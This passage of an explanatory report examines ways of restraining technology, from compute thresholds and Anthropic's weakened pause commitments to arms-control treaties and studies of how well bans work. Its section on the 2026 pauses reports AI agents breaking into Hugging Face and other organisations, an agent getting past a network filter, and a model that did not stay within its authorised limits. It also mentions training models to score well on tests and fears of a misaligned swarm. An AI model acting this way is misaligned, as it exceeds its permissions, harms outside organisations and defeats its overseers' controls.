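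Barnett also says that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should act early. But governments know least at that stage, which is the problem Collingridge described. Barnett would therefore begin with measures that keep a later halt possible without stopping development now. Governments would track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, make companies report what their models can do, and begin exchanging information with rivals. These measures would cost much less than a ban, but some would still be intrusive. He would require new chips to report their location constantly or stop working, and would discourage direct sales to small buyers, who would have to rent computing from large companies instead.

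### Lowering the limit

The simplest remedy for erosion is to lower the threshold as methods improve. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without passing a new law, much as the Montreal Protocol's members could tighten the limits on chemicals already on their list. It must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and *Article 51* lists algorithmic improvements as one reason. But "the state of the art" doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Keeping the same capabilities covered would require a lower threshold, while covering only the most advanced models might require a higher one. In July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

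Under a ban, the limit and the number of chips that people could own without inspection would both have to fall as fast as the required compute. Starting from 16 H100s, the number of chips would reach one in about 30 months if the required compute fell 3× a year, 19 months at 6× and 8 months at 60×. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

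Lowering the limit also makes compliance harder to verify. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that countries could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence, because such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and largely separate from the rest of the economy. The paper says verification has succeeded under these conditions in the past. The argument is plausible for a secret government project that fills a huge data centre. It is weaker for companies such as OpenAI and Google, which sell the models they train to millions of customers, and weaker still if a dangerous project needs only as many chips as an ordinary business owns.

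### Restricting research

Governments could try to slow the research that reduces how much compute AI training needs. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think a lasting ban would fail without such restrictions. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute requirements by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that no training limit would cover it.

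The proposal assumed progress of 3× a year. Scher published a higher estimate a month later, which strengthens the case that a ban would need to restrict research and makes the proposed limit seem less likely to hold.

Their plan would prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or weakens verification, while allowing work on specialised systems. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods.

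The plan would interfere with the work and freedom of many people who had done nothing dangerous. It would also be hard to enforce, since researchers could move to countries that refused to cooperate, and governments would be reluctant to let foreigners into classified laboratories. American secrecy about nuclear weapons did not stop the Soviet Union from testing one within four years, even though a bomb, unlike an algorithm, required large factories. AI systems that could do the research themselves would make interviews with researchers much less useful. If better data drives much of the progress, the restrictions would have to cover the companies that collect and write training data as well as those that design algorithms.

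### Measuring capability instead

A rule could depend directly on what a model can do, regardless of how little compute the developer used to train it. The EU's law already permits this, because the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities.

But capability is harder to measure than compute. Test results change with the wording of a question, the tools a model may use and how long it may work. Some tests contain errors, and others have little to do with real tasks. Ho and colleagues found that a single overall score for each model predicted most of its test results fairly well but did not capture some real differences. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better at coding than their overall scores implied and worse on a test that involved images. A developer can also train a model to do well on the tests without making it equally capable at other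 tasks.

Timing is a greater problem for a ban, because testing a finished model comes too late to stop anyone from making it. Developers could test a model at intervals during training, but they would have to recognise the danger before the model was capable enough to cause it. Barnett says current tests cannot support such precise limits.

Compute and tests work well together in laws that impose duties. Compute can identify in advance which models need close attention, and tests can then correct the mistakes. The EU allows for such corrections by letting developers contest the presumption and by designating models below the threshold. A regulator that misclassifies a model can change its decision later. A ban meant to keep a model from ever existing has to rely mainly on compute, so it is much more vulnerable to erosion.

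## AI companies' promises to pause, 2023 to 2026

Before any law set a compute threshold for AI, campaigners asked companies to pause voluntarily. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter. On 31 March, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it wasn't asking anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on sale.

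No leading company announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI may have done part of what the letter asked, but for its own reasons. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. That month Anthropic released Claude 2, and several companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that did not include a pause.

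Anthropic's chief executive still thinks pausing made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says nobody could explain what they would do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to show the dangers that researchers wanted to study. He compares studying those dangers in such weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is Collingridge's problem again, because stopping would have been easiest when people knew least about what needed fixing.

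### A promise to stop if safeguards are late

Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, three days before the six months ran out. The company promised to pause only if its models reached a stated level of danger before it had the safeguards for that level. A conditional promise like this requires little of a company until the condition is met. It also lets people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous agree on what to do if it does. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

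Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels on the levels that American laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. It put Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of misuse that caused something like thousands of deaths, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to be able to protect it from theft by criminals and terrorists. Before Anthropic released it, experts had to try to misuse it and fail.

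The tests had to give warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic measured training in "effective compute", which counts better methods as though they were extra computing power, so that the testing schedule would stay useful as methods improved, unlike a fixed compute threshold. It promised to test after every fourfold increase, and aimed to set the warning level at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would be dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test would then be just below two-thirds of the dangerous level (4 ÷ 6) at the next.

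Anthropic promised to pause training if tests suggested that a model was nearing a dangerous level of capability before the safeguards were ready. It would then check whether the result was a false alarm. If it was not, training could not resume until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would restrict access to its weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

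Anthropic allowed itself an exception for extreme emergencies, such as an imminent global catastrophe from a rogue state's reckless AI programme, but not for ordinary competition. It wrote in a footnote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for its own to do so. But nobody outside the company could enforce the policy, and the board could change it after consulting a trust that helps to oversee the company.

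### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

Anthropic loosened the policy before it dropped its promise to pause. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 the company raised the maximum gap between tests from three months to six and gave up the fixed safety margin. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

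Level 3 first applied that month. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, testers had found that the new Claude 4 Opus might help novices to build biological weapons. Anthropic explained the change by saying that the danger came mostly from many users getting round a model's safeguards, and hardly at all from a few employees who might steal it. This is plausible, but the company relaxed the rule just as it began to apply.

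Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to delay | whenever its safeguards are not ready for its models | when it has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors have strong safeguards and it does not |
| Whether competitors' conduct matters | no, except in an extreme emergency | yes, it decides whether the promise applies |
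| Safeguards for future models | a fixed list for each level, with later levels left open | a strong argument that the risk is contained |
| Published evidence | test results, where possible | a risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic's promises to delay in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* concern "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one year. The promises do not cover the case that worried Anthropic most, in which a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Version 3.4, of July 2026, still lists the appendix that contains these conditions.

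Anthropic withdrew the promise openly rather than circumventing it. The new policy took effect the day it was published, whereas Japan had to give two years' notice before leaving the Washington treaty. The company says it could have kept the old policy in name by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet. The promise would then have prevented nothing, and outsiders might have taken years to notice.

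### Anthropic's reasons and the replies to them

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. The tests had proved ambiguous, because its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The American government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to provide, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that protection against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible.

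The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful company could no longer do safety research on leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026).

Futurism described the change as the loss of Anthropic's core safety commitment and compared it with OpenAI's move away from its founding principles. Fortune reported Anthropic's view that it was being pragmatic rather than giving in to the market, but judged that Anthropic's own rules now constrained the company much less.

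Ambiguous test results are a weak reason for dropping the promise, because a company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous has as much reason to pause as to continue. Anthropic makes the narrower complaint that other companies and governments are not persuaded to act by ambiguous results. Competition is a stronger reason, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and it said then that their conduct would not excuse its own.

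The promise had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says that the need to meet level 3 made it develop better filters for dangerous requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research group GovAI, agrees that such policies became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws require companies to publish a safety plan, but not to pause.

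### Why stopping alone is expensive

An example with invented numbers shows the pressure. Two companies, A and B, share a market worth 6. If both pause or both continue, each gets 3, but a company that continues alone gets all 6. Each company that continues also adds 2 to each company's expected harm from an accident. The table gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
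| A pauses | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
| A continues | 4, −2 | −1, −1 |

Companies A and B each gain 1 by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get −1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. A penalty of more than 1 for continuing would make pausing the better choice. An agreement that ended as soon as either company broke it would do the same, provided each could see what the other was doing. Otherwise, one company could continue in secret while the other paused, and get 4 instead of 3.

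In this example, a lone pause costs A money but still makes both companies safer. Anthropic goes further, claiming that a lone pause by a careful company could make the world less safe. If that is right, even a company that did not care about profit should not pause alone. Anthropic's claim depends on whether the careful company's research and example prevent more harm than the company causes by speeding up the race.

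In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that being ahead accelerates the field but argues that good practices still spread. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that this draws others into both the race to build superintelligence and the race to be responsible, and that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low. Neither has measured the two effects.

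### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless stopped some of their work in 2026, after their AI systems had broken into other organisations during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Later that month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

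| Company and date of the news | What stopped | Preceding incident | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | training to prepare its latest models for release | the Hugging Face attack | two weeks |
| OpenAI, 18 August | its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | the Hugging Face attack | until 28 August |
| Anthropic, 31 August | outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | the three breaches | several weeks |
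| OpenAI, 25 September | other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | an agent in training got past a network filter | until OpenAI was confident of new safeguards |
| OpenAI, 28 September | the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests | beyond the planned date in October |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and from Axios. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's own halt, which paused some of the simulated tasks on which models practise during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success. Accounts of the September halt differ. The Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's report, links it to an agent that queried an outside chatbot on 20 September, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed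 American government websites over the summer. Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's news about GPT-6.1 Astra.

Outsiders could see that a model had not gone on sale, but they had to take the companies' word that training had halted. METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack, but that did not verify that OpenAI's chips were idle. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* had pointed out that laboratories had no way to confirm that a rival had stopped.

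The payoff table assumes that both companies share the harm equally, so it seems to rule out pauses like these. But a company whose agents attack a stranger's computers suffers much of the harm itself, through lost trust and possible lawsuits. The August halts were also too short to give a competitor much of an advantage, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A model that ignores its limits is also partly a faulty product, and delaying one shows little restraint. The September halt is better evidence of restraint, because it covered far more of OpenAI's work and the company tied its end to safeguards instead of a date.

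### Attempts to slow down together

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI capable of building its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. The company proposed a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the company cited arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model but gave few details. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

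About 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that the signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. This goal is aspirational, because the signatories did not agree to limit anything.

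Amodei took up the phrase in his essay of 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. In six to twelve months, he feared, such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet's computers. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once.
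2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including a way to verify it.

In the payoff example, the evaluators would let each company see what the other was doing. The second step needs help from governments because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted to keep chip controls on China so that a slowdown would not let China overtake the United States.

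Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. It also reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that xAI had raised $20 billion to build faster.

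The governments whose help the plan needed were less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. Each of the six companies agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge.

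Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. Its four kinds of oversight also don't limit how fast a company may go. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. However, the accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law, according to a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

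### What remained by December 2026

In his second essay, published in November, Amodei wrote that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every developer, because the answer would separate Amodei's fear of losing to China from his other reasons for continuing.

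Evaluators were already getting less access than promised, according to Mowshowitz's post of 2 December. He welcomes the work that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators do, but says neither company shows them everything an employee would see, because full access is expensive and would expose trade secrets. Competition is thus limiting evaluators' access, which was supposed to make joint restraint possible.

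Amodei now wants Congress to pass a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed at which AI may improve itself, and set a pace for the most advanced models. He says the law should not prevent states from passing stricter ones, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

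## What the cases share, and what studies of many restraints find

The warship treaties, the AI companies' promises to pause, and the five restraints discussed between them had different makers and aims. The table compares them.

| Restraint | Controlled quantity | Main way round it | Revised? | Alternative offered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warship treaties, 1922–36 | tonnage and gun size | redesign and substitution (cruisers), some violation | yes, in 1930 | carriers and smaller warships | fewer battleships until Japan withdrew |
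| Missile freeze, 1972 | launchers | erosion (more warheads per missile) | replaced by later treaties, which limited warheads from 1991 | none | few new launchers, several times as many warheads |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | production and consumption of listed chemicals | violation (smuggling, secret production) | often, mostly tighter | substitute chemicals, and money for poorer countries | almost complete phase-out |
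| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | nuclear material and equipment | violation, and relocation of suppliers | inspections and export rules tightened, treaty text unchanged | civilian nuclear technology | nine nuclear-armed states |
| AI chip controls, 2022 | processing score, at first with link speed | redesign, then smuggling and rented computing | yes, in both directions | weaker chips | China has less computing power, and its models trail by months |
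| Limits on training compute | operations used in training | erosion (better methods) | the EU can change its threshold but had not by July 2026 | in the proposed ban, existing models and specialised systems | laws impose duties, and nobody has tried a ban |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | dangerous capabilities, judged by tests | none, because the company withdrew it | yes, looser each time | none | ended in February 2026 |

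### Patterns and exceptions

In most of these cases people found a lawful way round the rule. Navies built cruisers, the superpowers put more warheads on each missile, and Nvidia slowed the links on a chip. Violations mattered most under the ozone and nuclear treaties, which nearly every country has joined and which ban something close to the harm itself. Someone in a member country who wants CFCs or a bomb usually has to break the rule to get them. The main exception is that the nuclear treaty appears to let members make nuclear fuel.

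Negotiators often chose which quantity to limit based on what they could count, and some of these quantities were poor measures of the harm. CFC production closely tracked the eventual damage, but the number of missile launchers was soon a poor guide to the number of warheads.

The speed of revision varied widely. The Montreal Protocol's members tightened their limits after three years. The naval powers took eight years to cap cruisers, and 19 years passed between the missile freeze and the first treaty to limit warheads. But frequent revision does not make a rule last if the people revising it want to loosen it. Anthropic rewrote its policy several times, and each version required less of the company than the one before.

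These rules prompted few of the inventions that weakened them. The United States was testing MIRVs well before the freeze, and developers look for cheaper training methods whether or not a law is based on how much computing power they use. The largest research effort prompted by a restraint was the search for CFC substitutes, which strengthened that restraint.

Technology does not explain every outcome. Japan left the naval treaties while they were still limiting its battleships, because its government wanted naval parity and control of more of China. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted six times as long as the freeze the same two leaders signed on the same day, largely because missile defences were a poor investment.

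Seven cases cannot show which of these features matters most, because they differ in so many ways. They are also famous, usually because they succeeded or failed conspicuously. Larger collections should give a better idea of what is typical, but they have selection problems too.

### Kelly's count of prohibitions

In *The Futility of Prohibition*, Kevin Kelly looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the past thousand years. He counted official bans on a specific technology by a nation, a culture or a religious group, but not bans by individuals or small places, and found about 40. A few lasted for centuries, such as Ming China's ban on ships for ocean exploration. Later bans were shorter, and Kelly concludes that a prohibition only postpones a technology, and for less time as technology changes faster.

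His chart of how long bans lasted includes only those that have ended, which makes recent bans look brief even if bans last as long as they used to. Suppose lawmakers introduced three bans in each of the years 1600, 1800 and 1950. In each group, one ban lasts 20 years, one 100 and one 300, so the average is 140. Someone then draws a chart in 2010 and leaves out the bans still in force.

| Bans introduced in | Ended by 2010 | Average length on the chart |
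|---|---|---|
| 1600 | all three | 140 years |
| 1800 | the 20-year and 100-year bans | 60 years |
| 1950 | the 20-year ban | 20 years |

The chart would show bans lasting only a seventh as long as before, even though lawmakers had behaved the same way throughout. A fairer method is to compare the share of bans from each period that were still in force at a given age, such as 50 years. In the example, that share is two-thirds for every period.

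A chart of finished bans leaves out some of the most important modern restraints because they haven't ended. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force for 56 years and the ban on biological weapons for 51, and the Montreal Protocol is 39 years old. The chart could still include the five-year missile freeze. The early part of such a chart may also mislead, because a medieval ban that lasted three years is less likely to have left a record than one that lasted three centuries.

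Bans may still be getting shorter, since faster technical change produces workarounds sooner, but Kelly's chart is not enough to establish this. The length of a ban is also a poor measure of its success, as the long-lived ban on interest on checking accounts showed. Kelly accepts that it is much harder to tell whether bans work while they are in force. He adds that a technology banned in one place will thrive in another. That is a fair description of relocation, but a weaker objection to a treaty that every country has joined.

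### Counting technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, the legal scholar who wrote the Verfassungsblog essay on restraint, lists about 160 candidate cases, roughly four times as many as Kelly. His list is longer because he includes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, whether or not anyone banned them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. For centuries English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

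Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is. They remember the weapons that armies used but rarely hear of those that a committee turned down. When they do hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it could never have worked.

Kelly's method misses restraints that are still in place, and a list of unbuilt technologies is likely to include many that nobody wanted very much. Governments dropped nuclear-powered aircraft because of both the risk and the cost, and the cost alone might have been enough. Conflicts of interest among officials ended the French hovertrain. Maas says the motives are often hard to separate, and that genuine worry about risks, treaties, reputation or public opinion explains only a few of the cases. Those few are the most useful for judging whether a government could choose to hold back from a technology it wants.

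The same difficulty affects counts of nuclear weapons programmes. Maas puts the number that governments started or considered at 31 to 38. Ten countries, including South Africa, have built the bomb, so about 70 percent of these programmes ended without one. Miller's stricter list includes only countries that seriously tried, and has 17 programmes, or 20 with the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Half of those 20 ended without a bomb. The higher rate includes governments that only considered a weapon, some of which may never have been close to wanting one.

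AI Impacts tries to deal with this by recording, for each of its cases, how much value someone gave up and what made them hold back. One of its cases is American nuclear power. In 1973 officials expected nuclear plants to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but the share has stayed at about a fifth since the late 1980s. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomic, and no company started building one between 1978 and 2013. The regulations were expensive, but demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis than utilities had planned for, and high interest rates made slow projects costly. The utilities therefore gave up less than the 1973 forecast implies.

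AI Impacts points out that no general law forbids geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research. This is a clearer case in one respect, because the opposition could hardly have mattered unless someone had wanted to do the research. It is harder to say how many governments would have gone on to use the technology.

The most convincing evidence that a limit held people back is what they do once they are free to act. The US Navy, for example, requested new battleships as the naval limits were ending. For a technology that nobody has ever built, there is usually no such moment to observe.

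### What measurements of treaties show

Treaties have dates and lists of members, so researchers can compare countries before and after they join. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues found 224 quantitative studies that had done this and combined the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. (This is Steven Hoffman, who works on global health law at York University in Toronto, not the Hoffman who studied interwar cruisers.)

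Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects that governments intended. The studies found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, after which child labour rose. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. That may be true, but nearly every country has ratified this convention, so researchers have almost no non-members to compare with its members.

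The review also looked for features that made treaties work better. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement helped, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that a new treaty outside trade and finance is unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

This conclusion depends on very few treaties. Yun, in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*, a news report for the broadcaster CTV, gives the numbers:

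| Subject | Treaties in the studies | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security | 28 | 0 |
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |

Of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance, only two had any enforcement, and both concerned the environment. Those two may have worked for reasons other than enforcement. The review included no security treaty with enforcement, so it cannot show whether enforcement would help arms control. It also left out agreements between two countries, such as the missile freeze, the ABM Treaty and New START.

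The researchers' method of comparing results also calls for some caution. Studies measured different things, such as child labour or foreign investment, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). An effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.25 gives a Z of 4, while an effect of 5 with a standard error of 5 gives a Z of only 1. A small effect measured precisely can therefore count for more than a large one measured imprecisely. Some of the gap between trade treaties and the rest could come from differences in data, because trade leaves decades of detailed customs records and secret weapons programmes do not.

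In the review's favour, its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already listed subject, enforcement and the number of member countries among the planned comparisons, so the researchers were not searching their data for whatever patterns turned up. The advantage of trade treaties is also plausible, because they are almost self-enforcing. If one country raises its tariffs, its partner can raise tariffs in return. Retaliation in kind does not work for a treaty against torture, because a government would not punish another country by torturing its own prisoners.

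Treaties from larger negotiations also seemed to have smaller effects, perhaps because diplomats weaken the terms until everyone can accept them. Effects were larger when researchers measured them from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that the negotiations themselves change what governments do. But governments may instead sign when they have already decided to change, as the naval powers partly had in 1922.

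### Why inspections can prevent an agreement

A government has to detect cheating on an arms treaty before it can punish it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) starts from the fact that an arms race wastes both sides' money. Two rivals would do better to agree on the balance of power that the race would lead to and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a country can let inspectors in to prove that it is keeping its word.

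Inspectors who check a base for forbidden missiles also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to give each side enough information to catch cheating, but not so much that either side could use it to win a war. When no level of inspection meets both conditions, the rivals keep arming even though both would prefer to stop.

Coe and Vaynman set this out as a model in which one country might arm in secret while another watches it. In each year the secret programme has a chance *p* of producing a weapon. If it fails, the watching country detects it with probability *d*. Avoiding an arms race or a war is worth *S* to the two countries together, and the watching country can offer the other up to that amount for keeping the agreement. If future losses count as much as present ones, the agreement can hold when

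[*p* + *d* × (1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *c*

where *G* is what the other country would gain from the weapon and *c* is the yearly cost of trying to build it. The left side is the reward that a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 0.1, *G* is 100 and *c* is 2, so cheating is worth 8. Avoiding the arms race is worth 20. Inspectors make detection more likely, but what they learn also makes attacking more tempting for the watching country. That country then has to keep more of the 20 for the agreement to be worthwhile to it, so it can offer the other country less.

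| How the country checks | Chance of detection | Most it can offer | Expected loss from cheating | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies, weapon hard to recognise | 10% | 20 | 3.8 | no |
| Satellites and spies, weapon easy to recognise | 50% | 20 | 11 | yes |
| Inspectors who learn little else | 50% | 16 | 8.8 | yes |
| Inspectors who learn a lot else | 50% | 12 | 6.6 | no |

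Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods of rivalry that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even when it had nothing to hide, because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure Germany stayed weak, while Britain opposed them because they would reveal its own weaknesses. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could watch from a distance.

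They also explain the success of the battleship limits this way, since spies could check compliance without inspectors. That is right about the number of battleships, but less true of the weight of cruisers, which Japan managed to understate.

The decision not to ban MIRVs is harder to fit into the theory. Kissinger's scientific advisers thought the United States could monitor a ban without inspectors, but Nixon wanted the weapons. Coe and Vaynman answer cases like this by arguing that a country expecting to win an arms race should negotiate for the same advantage and save the cost of the race. Their answer holds if the rival will concede in advance what it expects to lose. But in 1969 the Soviet Union was catching up, and there is little reason to think it would have accepted a permanent American lead.

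### Which technologies are easy to check

In 2023 Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, studied which technologies make the trade-off worst. Almost every weapon has some civilian counterpart, so they used two variables to examine how the two are related.

- Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship needs, but the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb.
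- Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Nuclear technology has a few important uses, mostly on isolated sites. Aircraft have hundreds, so someone inspecting an aircraft factory may learn about much more than the aircraft a treaty limits.

A treaty needs more inspection when military use is hard to distinguish from civilian use, and inspection reveals more secrets when the technology is highly integrated. Vaynman and Volpe applied these two variables to 24 military technologies. Because some changed over time, they counted 29 episodes.

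| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | 2 episodes, such as long-range missiles since 1970: agreement is easiest | 6 episodes, such as nuclear technology: agreement needs inspectors, and countries can accept them |
| Many uses | 16 episodes, such as warships and aircraft: countries rely on spying or restricted inspections | 5 episodes (cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970): agreement is least likely |

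They call the group with many uses and little outward difference a "dead zone". The ban on biological weapons is the only treaty they found there that limits what countries may possess.

The technologies that changed are the best test, because the governments stayed the same. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same rockets from the same sites. When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, it wanted to inspect both missile and space launch sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in silos, while space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American analysts could tell them apart, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections and the 1972 freeze became possible.

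Weapons in space, by contrast, became harder to limit over time. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence was confident that it could recognise a bomb in orbit. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, therefore needed no inspectors. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it. The Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the United States refused. In 1979 the two governments signed a second missile treaty, but their talks on anti-satellite weapons produced no agreement. General hostility between them cannot explain this difference.

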